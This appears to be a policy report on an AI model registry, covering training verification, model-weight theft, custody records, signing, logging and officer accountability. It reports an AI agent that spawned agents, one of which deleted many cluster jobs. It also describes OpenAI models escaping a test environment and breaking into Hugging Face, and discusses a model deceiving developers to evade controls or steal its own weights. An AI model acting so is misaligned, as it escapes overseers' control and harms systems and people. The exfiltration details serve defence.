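The office would learn a good deal from these checks about how Company A obtained its data, but not whether the company trained Model M only on those data. To verify that, it would need a secure cluster able to replay the training of a model this size, a method that covers reinforcement learning, and exact arithmetic without the fivefold slowdown. Even then, it would probably have to rely on samples and might miss a small addition to the training data.

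The office can prepare for those tools by requiring Company A to keep its checkpoints, seeds and reading order. Baker and colleagues suggest saving programs until methods of checking them improve, since the prospect of a later check may deter cheating now. At two bytes per parameter, the weights in one Model M checkpoint take up 800 gigabytes, so a hundred of them would need less space than the training data. Replay also needs the training program's other saved values, which can take several times as much space as the weights. Company A should keep all of this in its own secure storage, because every checkpoint is another copy of the weights that someone could steal.

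## How model weights are stolen, and what custody records can prevent

The last checkpoint that Company A stores for the registry office is the finished Model M. Anyone who copies it gets a model that took 1.12 × 10^26 operations to train, and pays only to run it. At roughly 8 × 10^11 operations per token, a thief could generate 140 trillion tokens before using as much computing as Company A used for training. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for generating a thousand tokens.

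Company A also can't shut off a stolen copy on somebody else's machines. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but Thiergart (2025) warns in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that whoever steals the weights can remove that training. The same is true of weights that a company publishes. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless".

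It is less clear how long a stolen copy stays valuable, since newer models soon match older ones at lower cost. But Anthropic expects the incentive to steal to grow, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post reviewing the company's report. As developers make it harder to misuse or imitate their models through ordinary access, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

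The defender's main advantage is that weights are bulky. Model M's 800 gigabytes would take about 17.8 hours to send at 100 megabits per second. Compressing the model from two bytes per parameter to four bits reduces it to 200 gigabytes, which would take about 4.4 hours but is still a large file to hide. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studies how compression helps a thief get weights out of a data centre. Thiergart notes that a valuable training secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which an engineer could memorise. A company can't track copies of an idea the way it can realistically track copies of its weights.

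### RAND's five security levels

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from RAND's 2024 study. RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, grouped into nine classes. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real systems.

The study sorts attackers into five grades by skill and resources. With the experts' help, the researchers scored how likely each grade was to succeed if it used each route against an average technology company. Eight routes appeared infeasible for the three weaker grades but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Each of the five security levels describes a system that should withstand one grade of attacker, and each higher level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

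| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures for copies and records |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Log of access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only; log of every sensitive action; monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central, restricted storage; approval by several people; continuous monitoring |
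| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware protection for the logs; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

A company at SL2 already keeps detailed logs, yet RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 adds protection largely by giving fewer people access and making them work through software that prevents them from copying the weights.

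RAND presents the lists of measures as benchmarks and warns that they are not a complete standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but not about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical.

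Limits on outgoing data caused another heated dispute. Model M's answers are text, at about four bytes per token, so a group of machines producing 100,000 tokens a second needs only 3.2 megabits per second to send them. If Company A capped the connection at that speed, sending out the full weights would take 23 days, and the compressed version almost six. Supporters consider such limits extremely useful, while opponents reply that they don't work and would seriously hamper legitimate use, such as moving weights between data centres.

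RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that the most advanced measures might take about five years to develop and install. A later RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares four ways to get companies to adopt such measures, from voluntary cooperation to a law with government inspectors. Under the strictest approach, a company registers its model and completes a self-assessment, then submits a security plan for officials to review and approve. Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to give the best protection against foreign states and to impose the highest costs on industry. A plain register can provide the first step, but approving security plans would be a form of licensing.

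### Where developers stand

No frontier developer is known to have published an independent assessment of its RAND security level (SL), so the public evidence consists of estimates and partial admissions. Thiergart's own estimate in May 2025 was that most frontier developers were at about the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops.

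Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. It aims to give American developers the option of SL5 security within three years of her talk, ideally sooner. She expects this to require cooperation between AI companies, cloud providers and the government. Some basic questions remain open, including whether a model at SL5 could serve customers at all, since the safest network has no connection to the outside world.

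According to Anthropic's August 2026 report, the company's defences are meant to stop criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer has reached the standard needed to stop them. The company lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access to weights. However, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the public version redacts caveats about six of the ten without identifying which six.

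On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both at or below RAND's security level 3 (SL3). According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the grades came from two unnamed people and Reuters could not verify them. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

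The newspaper's grades are therefore weak evidence about the exact level, but they fit Anthropic's own account of what it can't stop and are close to Thiergart's estimate from 18 months earlier. For now, a registry office should assume that a determined foreign intelligence service could steal a leading developer's weights.

### What a custody record does against each class of theft

How useful a chain of custody is depends on whether the thief has to go through the system that keeps the record. The classes below are RAND's, in simpler words.

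| Class of route | What a custody record can do |
|---|---|
| Human intelligence, such as bribery, blackmail or planted employees | Deter some insiders and narrow the list of suspects |
| Routes around the main security, such as wrong settings or spare copies | Reveal spare copies before anyone takes them |
| Suppliers and their software | Show which outside firms hold copies, but not whether their software is safe |
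| Stolen passwords and accounts | Show which account the thief used, though its owner may be innocent |
| Physical access | Show where each copy should be, so that somebody notices if a storage device is missing |
| Unauthorised code | Little, if the intruder can change or avoid the log |
| Attacks on the access system itself | Little, for the same reason |
| Eavesdropping and access to isolated networks | Little, because the thief may never open a recorded copy |
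| Routes specific to AI | Nothing against imitation through outputs; little against flaws in AI software |

Custody records seem most naturally suited to theft by insiders. Suppose 60 people have some access to Model M and a copy turns up on a rival's computers. If the record shows that only four of them handled that version, investigators can start with those four. Employees who know this have a reason not to steal the weights, and an employee who is being blackmailed can truthfully tell the blackmailer that the company would notice. The deterrent is much weaker for someone who plans to leave the country before anyone reads the log.

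The record must also cover people outside the company. Company A rents its machines, so some employees of the cloud provider could also copy Model M. If the record lists only Company A's own staff, investigators may examine 60 people when the person who copied the model is not among them.

The strongest argument for a custody record is that it helps a company find forgotten copies. RAND warns that even if one system is well protected, thieves can still get the weights from a less secure copy elsewhere. Company A might have a hundred checkpoints, a compressed version for testing and a backup at a second site. When it compares its storage with the record, it may find a copy with no entry, such as one on a researcher's laptop, and can delete that copy before anyone steals it.

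Custody records can also help prevent careless transfers. If every transfer needs a recorded recipient, purpose and authorization, the sender has to consider whether the recipient should have the weights at all. Company A can later use the record to see who should confirm that a borrowed copy has been deleted, although the recipient could lie.

Custody records are much weaker against an intruder who controls the machines that write them. The intruder may be able to delete the log entry or copy the weights without creating one. The record would then show an unbroken chain of custody for weights that had already been stolen. RAND includes hardware protection for logs only from SL4 up, and the Financial Times' sources place Anthropic and OpenAI below that level.

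Logs can fail without an attacker. Anthropic's August report describes an employee whose AI use the company wasn't logging. The employee gave an AI agent a task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone, but without a record it can't confirm why the agent acted as it did. In another case, a setting that turned off some safety filters for eleven months also turned off the record of what they would have caught. A theft of weights would be harder to notice than the deleted jobs, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

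AI agents also make it harder to establish who held a copy. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and unknown software flaws, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that developers should treat their models as a new kind of insider. If a log names only the owner of an account, investigators could blame an employee for something an agent did.

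### Imitation through a model's outputs

RAND's list of thefts includes imitation, in which someone distills a model without the developer's consent. The imitator uses only the model's answers and does not copy its weights, so even a complete record of every copy of Model M would not show the imitation.

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six China-based companies of large-scale distillation of the American models Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

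International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* gives some figures from the companies. In February Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese laboratories. In September OpenAI linked more than 15,000 users to one campaign and attributed the core of it to people connected with Moonshot AI. Moonshot AI has denied building its models by distillation. Nobody has published the server logs or training data that outsiders would need to check the later claims about GPT-6 Astra.

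For distillation, the useful records are those of customer accounts and requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Even if that is right, the improvement did not come from custody of the weights. A registry meant to cover distillation therefore needs to request information about it separately, perhaps in the field for monitoring after release.

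### Known leaks and thefts

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed theft of a leading closed model's weights. The known leaks happened in other circumstances. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recalled, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

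Meta was sharing its model, LLaMA, with approved researchers when somebody posted it online. After a Mistral model leaked, the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both companies had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody needed to break into their data centres. A custody record would have given each company a list of recipients to question. The record would have been more useful if each recipient's copy had carried a different hidden mark, because the company could then have traced the leaked copy to its recipient.

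The larger group of cases involves documents, code, conversations or access to a model:

- Google: Thiergart describes an engineer who took more than 500 documents about the company's chip designs.
- OpenAI, July 2026: three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security firm, reached the company's private code. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes this as security testing.
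- Anthropic, disclosed in August 2026: contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the unreleased Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they took no weights.
- Anthropic, October 2026: a start-up called Cathedral got into the company's sales and personnel systems in under 12 hours. It reached salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Anthropic said the intruders did not reach the weights or the code.
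- OpenAI, October 2026: the FBI arrested an engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, Infobae also reports.

A custody record for weights would not have helped in any of these cases. The contractors' case is the closest to weight theft, because they could use a powerful model without permission. But they used it through an interface, so Anthropic could cut them off, and it did so within 90 minutes of learning what had happened. It could not have done that if they had taken a copy of the weights.

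Infobae argues that each AI laboratory is in effect two companies, one that guards its models closely and another that runs on ordinary office software. The October break-in at Anthropic came through the office software. It doesn't show how well the models are protected, since Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum. Cathedral sells security services, and Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the implications for national security.

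The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by the best-equipped attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew about had never become public. A state that stole Model M to use in its own laboratories would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and its copy might never appear anywhere Company A could find it.

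### How far "prevention" is the right word

A record prevents a theft only if a person or software acts on it in time. At 100 megabits per second, the compressed Model M takes 4.4 hours to copy out. An employee who reviews the previous day's log each morning would be too late, as would an official who sees a summary twice a year.

Custody records can prevent the theft of stray copies, because a regular count lets Company A remove them before a thief finds them. They can also prevent theft through transfers if the storage system releases no copy until it has written an entry and a second person has approved the transfer. The approval is the main safeguard, but the approver needs the record to know how many copies already exist and who has them.

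Custody records can deter theft by insiders rather than prevent it. Against a capable outside intruder, they can usually help only after the theft. If its log survives, Company A can tell officials which version the thief took, what safeguards that version had and which other copies were exposed to the same weakness. Officials can then warn possible victims and protect the remaining copies, but they can't get the weights back.

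A complete custody record is therefore poor evidence that a company's weights are secure. The registry should show the company's security grade next to the record, because a company at SL2 can keep thorough records even after a foreign intelligence service has stolen its model.

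## Keeping a chain of custody for model weights

A custody record is useful to Company A only if it covers every copy of Model M, including copies that nobody meant to keep. Security standards, software-signing tools and ordinary stock control each supply part of the procedure:

1. Decide what counts as a copy, and give each copy a serial number.
2. Hash and sign each version of the weights.
3. Assign every copy a custodian and a place.
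4. Require two people to approve each new copy, transfer and deletion.
5. Log all access in a record that nobody can silently alter.
6. Regularly compare the log with scans of the company's storage.
7. Destroy copies that the company no longer needs, and certify the destruction.

### What counts as a copy

For this purpose, a copy is any set of data from which somebody could rebuild a working version of the model. That includes the finished file, checkpoints, fine-tuned versions, backups and compressed versions, since a thief could use any of them.

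Companies tend to lose track of the less obvious copies. RAND mentions checkpoints left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to be temporary. It also gives examples from outside AI. An employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had records of 17.5 million people on a laptop that was stolen, and attackers found backups of Uber's user data in a less secure part of the company's systems.

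Copies split across machines are harder to count. Model M's 800 gigabytes of weights don't fit on one chip, so a group of machines runs the model together, each holding part of the weights. Company A should record the group as one copy and list every machine in it. Once Model M is on sale, hundreds of these groups may start and stop in a day. Software can log them automatically, so the regular count only has to cover stored copies.

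Cloud storage systems often duplicate files in case a disk fails. Duplicates that nobody can read separately count as a single copy, but a backup that somebody could restore on its own counts as another.

Each version needs its own running total of copies. Company A therefore counts the hundred or so checkpoints it keeps for a possible replay of training separately from the finished Model M, version 1. Compressed copies count toward the version they came from.

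### Hashing and signing

Company A can hash its weights the same way it hashes its training data. Suppose it stores Model M as 160 files of 5 gigabytes each. The list of their hashes takes up about 5 kilobytes, and a computer that reads 2 gigabytes a second can recompute them all in under seven minutes.

Identical copies have the same hash, so a hash can't show which copy leaked, and each copy also needs a serial number. A hash also can't identify an altered copy. If somebody compresses Model M, every file gets a new hash with no visible relation to the old one, even though the model behaves in much the same way.

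A digital signature ties the list of hashes to the company. The company has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key that anyone may have. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature from the list, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the list. If one bit of a weight file changes, the file's hash no longer matches the one on the signed list, and nobody can sign a replacement list without the private key.

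An industry group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature can cover a model's weights, its configuration files and even its datasets. The signature is in a separate file, so a developer can sign a model without repackaging it. NVIDIA already signs model versions in this format.

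The format has an optional section for further facts, but that section was not yet supported in June 2025. The working group planned to add details such as training data sources, model version and hardware. For now, Company A would have to keep its own record of serial numbers, custodians and locations.

A signature shows who issued a model and whether anyone has altered it, but it doesn't prevent copying. A stolen copy of Model M would still pass the check. Signing therefore mainly helps people who download models and want to avoid tampered versions. Inside Company A, a custodian can use signatures to confirm that the right weights arrived, and the company can set its machines to load only weights with a valid signature.

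Sharif's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, comes closer to covering custody. Sharif proposes signing both full-precision and compressed weights, and tying keys to particular running instances of a model. Sharif cites research reporting an 88.7% success rate for planting malicious weights in compressed models that passed standard security checks. That is a good reason for Company A to sign each compressed version when it makes one, although Sharif's full scheme is only a proposal.

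### Custodians, places and approvals

Each copy needs one person responsible for it. The record should also give the copy's exact location, such as a particular machine in a particular building, so that someone can go and check.

The most detailed plan for controlling these places is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), an early draft from the SL5 Task Force for use by 2028 or 2029. It would keep the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single facility. Only tested and signed code could run there, so an employee could not simply type a command to copy the weights. No network would directly connect two enclaves. Anything too large for an enclave's restricted outbound connection would have to travel on an encrypted drive, which one custodian could sign out and another could sign in.

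This would make custody much simpler but could slow research. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across distant sites may become infeasible. They speculate that the sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

Under the draft, any operation on the weights needs approval from two people. At least one must be a custodian who has passed the strictest of five levels of vetting. Company A could enforce this with software that waits for both approvals, or split the decryption key so that neither person can unlock the weights alone. The draft repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating the duty, which makes collusion harder. Company A should also choose the two people from different teams, and it shouldn't count an AI agent working under an employee's account as the second person.

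Emergency access can bypass all of this. Experts told RAND that a few people in operations or legal departments may have access to every encryption key, even at companies with several layers of defence. Company A should list these people in the custody record and require a written explanation each time one of them uses that access.

Company A also has to know which machine it is sending weights to, especially when somebody else owns it. Remote attestation can help with this, using a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each AI chip. When the chip starts, it hashes the basic software it loads and signs the result with that key. Company A checks the signature before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, and can then record the chip's identity as the copy's location.

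Current chips can't fully support this. In 2024 RAND found strong agreement that developers should adopt confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, but judged it not yet ready for production. Two years later Thiergart and colleagues still list important gaps. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate memory and check code, and commercial designs don't account for physical attacks. An attacker might also extract weights by combining individually authorised operations. Even perfect attestation would confirm only the state of the receiving machine, so Company A still wouldn't know whether somebody had copied the weights elsewhere.

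### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

RAND expects a company at security level 2 to keep its log in a "write-but-no-edit" system, where software can add entries but not change them. One way to make later changes visible is to link the entries with hashes:

h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

Here H is the hash function and h(n) is the hash stored with entry n. Because each hash depends on the one before it, changing entry 40 in a log of 1,000 entries changes every hash from the 40th to the 1,000th. Anyone who kept a copy of the original final hash can detect the change.

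An intruder who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes in moments. The method therefore works only if somebody else holds a recent hash. Company A could automatically send its latest hash to the registry office every day. An intruder could then make undetected changes only to entries added since the last hash was sent.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a similar log for signatures. Sigstore is an open-source signing project whose tool gives a training program a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log, which the company can monitor for models that a rogue insider has signed in its name. A public log might reveal that an unreleased model exists, but Maruseac and colleagues note that the OpenSSF format also works with private Sigstore systems.

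These tools protect entries after somebody has made them. Someone who copies weights outside the approved system leaves no entry, so Company A also has to search its machines.

### Destroying a copy

Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free, so someone with the disk may be able to recover the contents. RAND points to several companies that threw out hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. Company A can overwrite the space or physically destroy the drive. If each copy of the weights has its own encryption key, the company can instead destroy every copy of that key.

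The certificate of destruction should list the copy's serial number, the drive, the method, the time, and the names of the person who destroyed the copy and a witness. Someone should then check the drive, because a certificate can be wrong. Even a correct certificate can't rule out that somebody duplicated the weights beforehand.

### Reconciling Model M's copies

At its last count, Company A had 12 registered copies of Model M, version 1. It has since made two more, one for a test cluster and one as a backup, and destroyed an older backup.

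| Item | Copies |
|---|---|
| Registered at the last count | 12 |
| Created since then | +2 |
| Destroyed since then | −1 |
| Expected now | 13 |
| Found by the scan | 14 |

The scan looks for the known hashes, but it also has to search for altered copies. It should flag very large files, files in formats that developers use for weights, and large encrypted files with no registered owner.

When the totals don't match, the security team isolates the extra copy but doesn't delete it, since it may be evidence. The team suspends transfers of Model M and matches each file to a serial number to find out which one is extra. It then checks when the file appeared, which account created it and whether anyone has read it since. Several innocent causes are possible:

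| Possible cause | How to check | What to do if confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| The scan counted one file twice | Compare the physical storage locations | Correct the scan |
| The log entry was late | Compare the time of the scan with pending approvals | Add the entry, with a note of the delay |
| Somebody certified a destruction that failed | Look for the serial number of the destroyed copy | Destroy it properly and review the certificate |
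| Backup software made a copy automatically | Check the backup schedule and the account that created the file | Register or destroy the copy, and change the setting |
| A researcher made a temporary copy | Ask the researcher and check who has opened it | Destroy the copy and remove the permission that allowed it |

Suppose the extra file has the serial number of the old backup. The custodian signed the certificate when the deletion program started, but the program later failed. The team destroys the file properly and adds a correction to the log, without changing the original entry. The team must still check whether anyone used the backup in the meantime, because an innocent mistake can expose a copy to theft.

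If none of these explanations fits, somebody may have put the copy there to send it out later. The team should treat this as an attempted theft and check what data has left the network.

Even if a scan had found 13 copies, a registered drive could have been missing and an unregistered copy could have kept the total at 13. The team has to match the copies one by one, even when the totals agree.

### Why stolen weights leave no shortage

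Nuclear plant operators do a similar calculation. They take the material on hand at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what is physically there. If a thief takes 5 kilograms of uranium from a store of 100, only 95 are left.

Weights are different because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. If an intruder sends Model M directly from a registered copy to an outside machine, the next scan still finds the expected 13 copies. The earlier scan found a fourteenth copy only because it was on Company A's own storage. The record must therefore also cover every time the weights are copied and the amount of data leaving the network.

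Harack, Trager and colleagues compare AI with civilian nuclear energy in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which considers how states could check one another's compliance with agreements. They think AI agreements resembling those for earlier sensitive technologies would be about as verifiable. Rules about what computers do are much harder to check. They would concentrate on AI chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. Company A can apply the same idea by metering the physical connections through which its weights would have to leave.

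Suppose hardware limits outgoing data from the machines with Model M to 3.2 megabits per second, or 34.6 gigabytes a day. A 200-gigabyte compressed copy would take almost six days to leave. If Company A scans every four days, no more than 138 gigabytes can leave through that connection between scans, so a thief would have to compress the model much further to get it out in that time. Thiergart and colleagues recommend a physical cap like this because it limits the loss even when nobody notices the theft.

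Company A should also compare the traffic with the model's recorded output. If the day's answers come to 20 gigabytes but the meter shows 33, the other 13 gigabytes need an explanation, because at that rate a compressed copy of the weights could leave in about 15 days.

Small leaks are harder to detect. If normal measurement error is 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who stays within it could take the compressed model in 200 days. Nuclear operators have a similar problem, since small losses of material can look like weighing errors. Traffic records also don't show a drive that somebody carries out of the building, so custody needs physical searches.

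### Cloud hosts, partners and published weights

Company A rents its machines, so the cloud provider physically holds most copies of Model M. Sherman (2025) argues in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, that existing standards for access control, monitoring and encryption already cover many risks to AI data. He suggests considering data in storage, in transit and in use separately.

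Company A can encrypt Model M's weights in storage and in transit and keep the keys itself. But ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a copy is most exposed to the provider while the model is running.

Sherman also recommends that organisations "Know Your Supplier", which includes checking that vendors and partners have suitable controls. Company A's contract should require the provider to log its own employees' access, disclose any automatic backups and certify that it has destroyed old disks. It should also set a deadline for telling Company A about a breach.

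Partners often don't need a copy of the weights. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it distributed unreleased weights to no outsider except Microsoft. Other organisations used its most capable models through an API. For auditors who need closer access, *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish) proposes secure reading rooms, where they can examine the model without a new copy leaving the developer. The idea is borrowed from fields such as nuclear energy.

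If a partner does need the weights, both organisations should keep records. The partner signs a receipt that matches Company A's transfer entry, takes part in each count and gets permission before making another copy. When the work ends, it certifies that it has destroyed every copy. Company A can't independently confirm this, which is a good reason to give out as few copies as possible.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer needs to track copies of that version. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies once a model is public. Company A would record the release date, file the signed list of hashes so that people can check their downloads, and stop counting copies. It should keep tracking related versions it hasn't published, such as a checkpoint from before it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. Sharing weights with a few approved researchers, as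 Meta did before LLaMA leaked, does not count as publication, so those copies still need custodians.

### What to file and what to keep

A thief could use a complete map of Model M's copies to find the least protected building or the custodian easiest to bribe. Harack and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for states, where the openness needed to show compliance may make them less secure.

The registry office needs enough information to notice an unusual change and to know whom to question. Company A should file:

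- the number of stored copies in each class of location, such as its own storage, a cloud provider or a partner
- the organisations that hold them, and the name of one chief custodian
- the date of the last count, and any difference that Company A hasn't explained
- the latest hash of the log.

The number of copies would let an official ask, for example, why it had risen from 13 to 60. The names of the organisations provide the information about possession of the weights that Executive Order 14110 once required. The other custodians' names should stay with Company A, along with addresses, machine identifiers, encryption keys, transfer routes and the log itself.

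After a suspected theft, the office could demand the log within 24 hours and compare it with the hashes on file, though officials would still have to check whether the entries were true in the first place. For Model M, the field might read:

| Field | Entry | Update when |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of custody for the weights | Version 1: 13 stored copies, of which 9 are with the cloud provider, 3 in Company A's own storage and 1 with a partner; names of both organisations; chief custodian; date of last count, no unexplained difference; hash of the log | Hash daily; totals after each count; any new organisation before it receives a copy |

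### What New York requires

New York's law covers some of this. The text published by the New York State Senate requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. A developer that redacts the published framework must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

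The Act sets no minimum standard for this protection. It does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so Company A must use two-person approval if it promises to, but companies that promise less have less to comply with. It is also unclear whether "unreleased" covers the weights of a model that customers can use through an API but can't download. The sensible reading is that it does, and the state office could confirm this in a rule.

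The larger gap is in reporting. Theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole Model M and nobody was hurt, Company A would not have to report the theft under that clause. The 72-hour deadline might start months later, after somebody used the stolen copy to cause harm and Company A learned of the connection. By then officials would have lost the chance to warn likely victims or protect other copies.

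Another clause could cover a model that steals its own weights. It requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The requirement applies even if no one is injured, so a developer might have to report an escape by Model M where it would not have to report an identical theft by a person.

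The state office may be able to close the gap without a new statute, because the Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. The office should require confidential notice within 72 hours of any confirmed theft of weights, even if no one has been hurt. The same rule should cover an extra copy or outgoing traffic that a company still can't explain after 72 hours of investigation. A developer might object that the legislature deliberately limited reporting to thefts that cause injury, and a court might have to decide whether the office can go further.

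The Act exempts critical safety incident reports from the state's public records law, but a notice of a theft that injured no one would not clearly qualify. The legislature should extend the exemption to these notices, because other thieves could learn where to look from a public notice of an unexplained copy. Filing a notice also shouldn't count against a developer, or companies will have a reason to scan less carefully.

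## Appointing an accountable officer

If Company A finds an unexplained copy of Model M, someone there has to decide whether to suspend transfers, call the registry office or wait for another scan. The model's entry still needs that person's name. If the form specified only a "responsible person", companies would give very different answers, because the phrase fits several jobs.

### Four jobs that a form can confuse

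Suppose a registry official telephones Company A on a Sunday night because a copy of Model M has appeared on a stranger's server. The official might reach any of these people:

- a contact, who takes the message and passes it on
- a compliance manager, who checks that employees follow the law and the company's own procedures
- a certifying executive, who has signed a statement that the company complied and can explain the checks behind it
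- an accountable officer, who can order the company to do something about the copy that night.

In a small company, one person might do all four jobs. In a large one, the certifying executive may know how the company prepared its statement but have no authority over the machines that hold the weights. A registration should therefore cover each job separately and state what the officer may order without anyone else's permission.

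### What AI rules have required

New York only requires developers to list three contacts for inquiries. The text published by the New York State Senate sets no minimum rank for them, so a developer could list three junior lawyers.

New York nearly required more. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), required a large developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". That clause didn't require developers to name one individual, and they could redact the published protocol to protect employees' privacy. The amendment of March 2026 replaced the whole article. Developers must now describe the "internal governance practices" that support their safety frameworks, according to the law firm Wiley, but each company can decide whether those include a named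 person. A large developer that names an officer in its framework must keep one, because the Act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, a 2024 bill on frontier models, covered two of the four jobs. Developers would have had to designate senior personnel to make sure that employees and contractors followed the company's safety protocol, and to monitor and report on how it was carried out. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a compliance statement for the state attorney general every year, starting within 30 days of a model's first use or release.

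The statement had to assess how much harm the model could do and how likely the company's protocol was to fall short. It also had to explain how the signing officer had verified compliance, including the documents the officer had read, the tests that supported the statement and any outsiders the officer had relied on. A register could usefully require the same explanation, since a signature alone doesn't show whether the officer checked anything. An outside auditor would also have reported each year on the company's "designation and empowerment" of its senior compliance staff.

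An earlier draft of California's SB 1047 called for certification under penalty of perjury, but the final text required only a signed statement. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024).

The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (in *AI Act Documents*) divides responsibility for a model's systemic risks among several parts of a company. A board committee or another independent body oversees how these risks are managed. Executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors risk management and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or similar party tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements.

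This division makes it hard for one manager to hide a problem, but it doesn't give the authorities one person who answers for the model. An official with an urgent question might have to try several executives before finding the right one.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has a similar gap. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promises to empower an internal team to check that its safety controls work, to hire an external auditor, and to make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring the company fixes any problems. The signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's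 *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. The board committee would be well placed to receive a complaint about the officer, but it couldn't respond to the Sunday-night call.

| Scheme | Who holds the responsibility | Nearest job | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 | Three contacts | Contact | In effect from 1 January 2027 |
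| RAISE Act as first signed | Senior personnel | Compliance manager | Replaced in March 2026 |
| SB 1047 | Senior personnel; chief technology officer or above | Compliance manager and certifying executive | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU Code of Practice | Board committee, executives, risk officer, auditor | Divided among several people | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Internal team, external auditor, board committee | None; no individual named | Voluntary |
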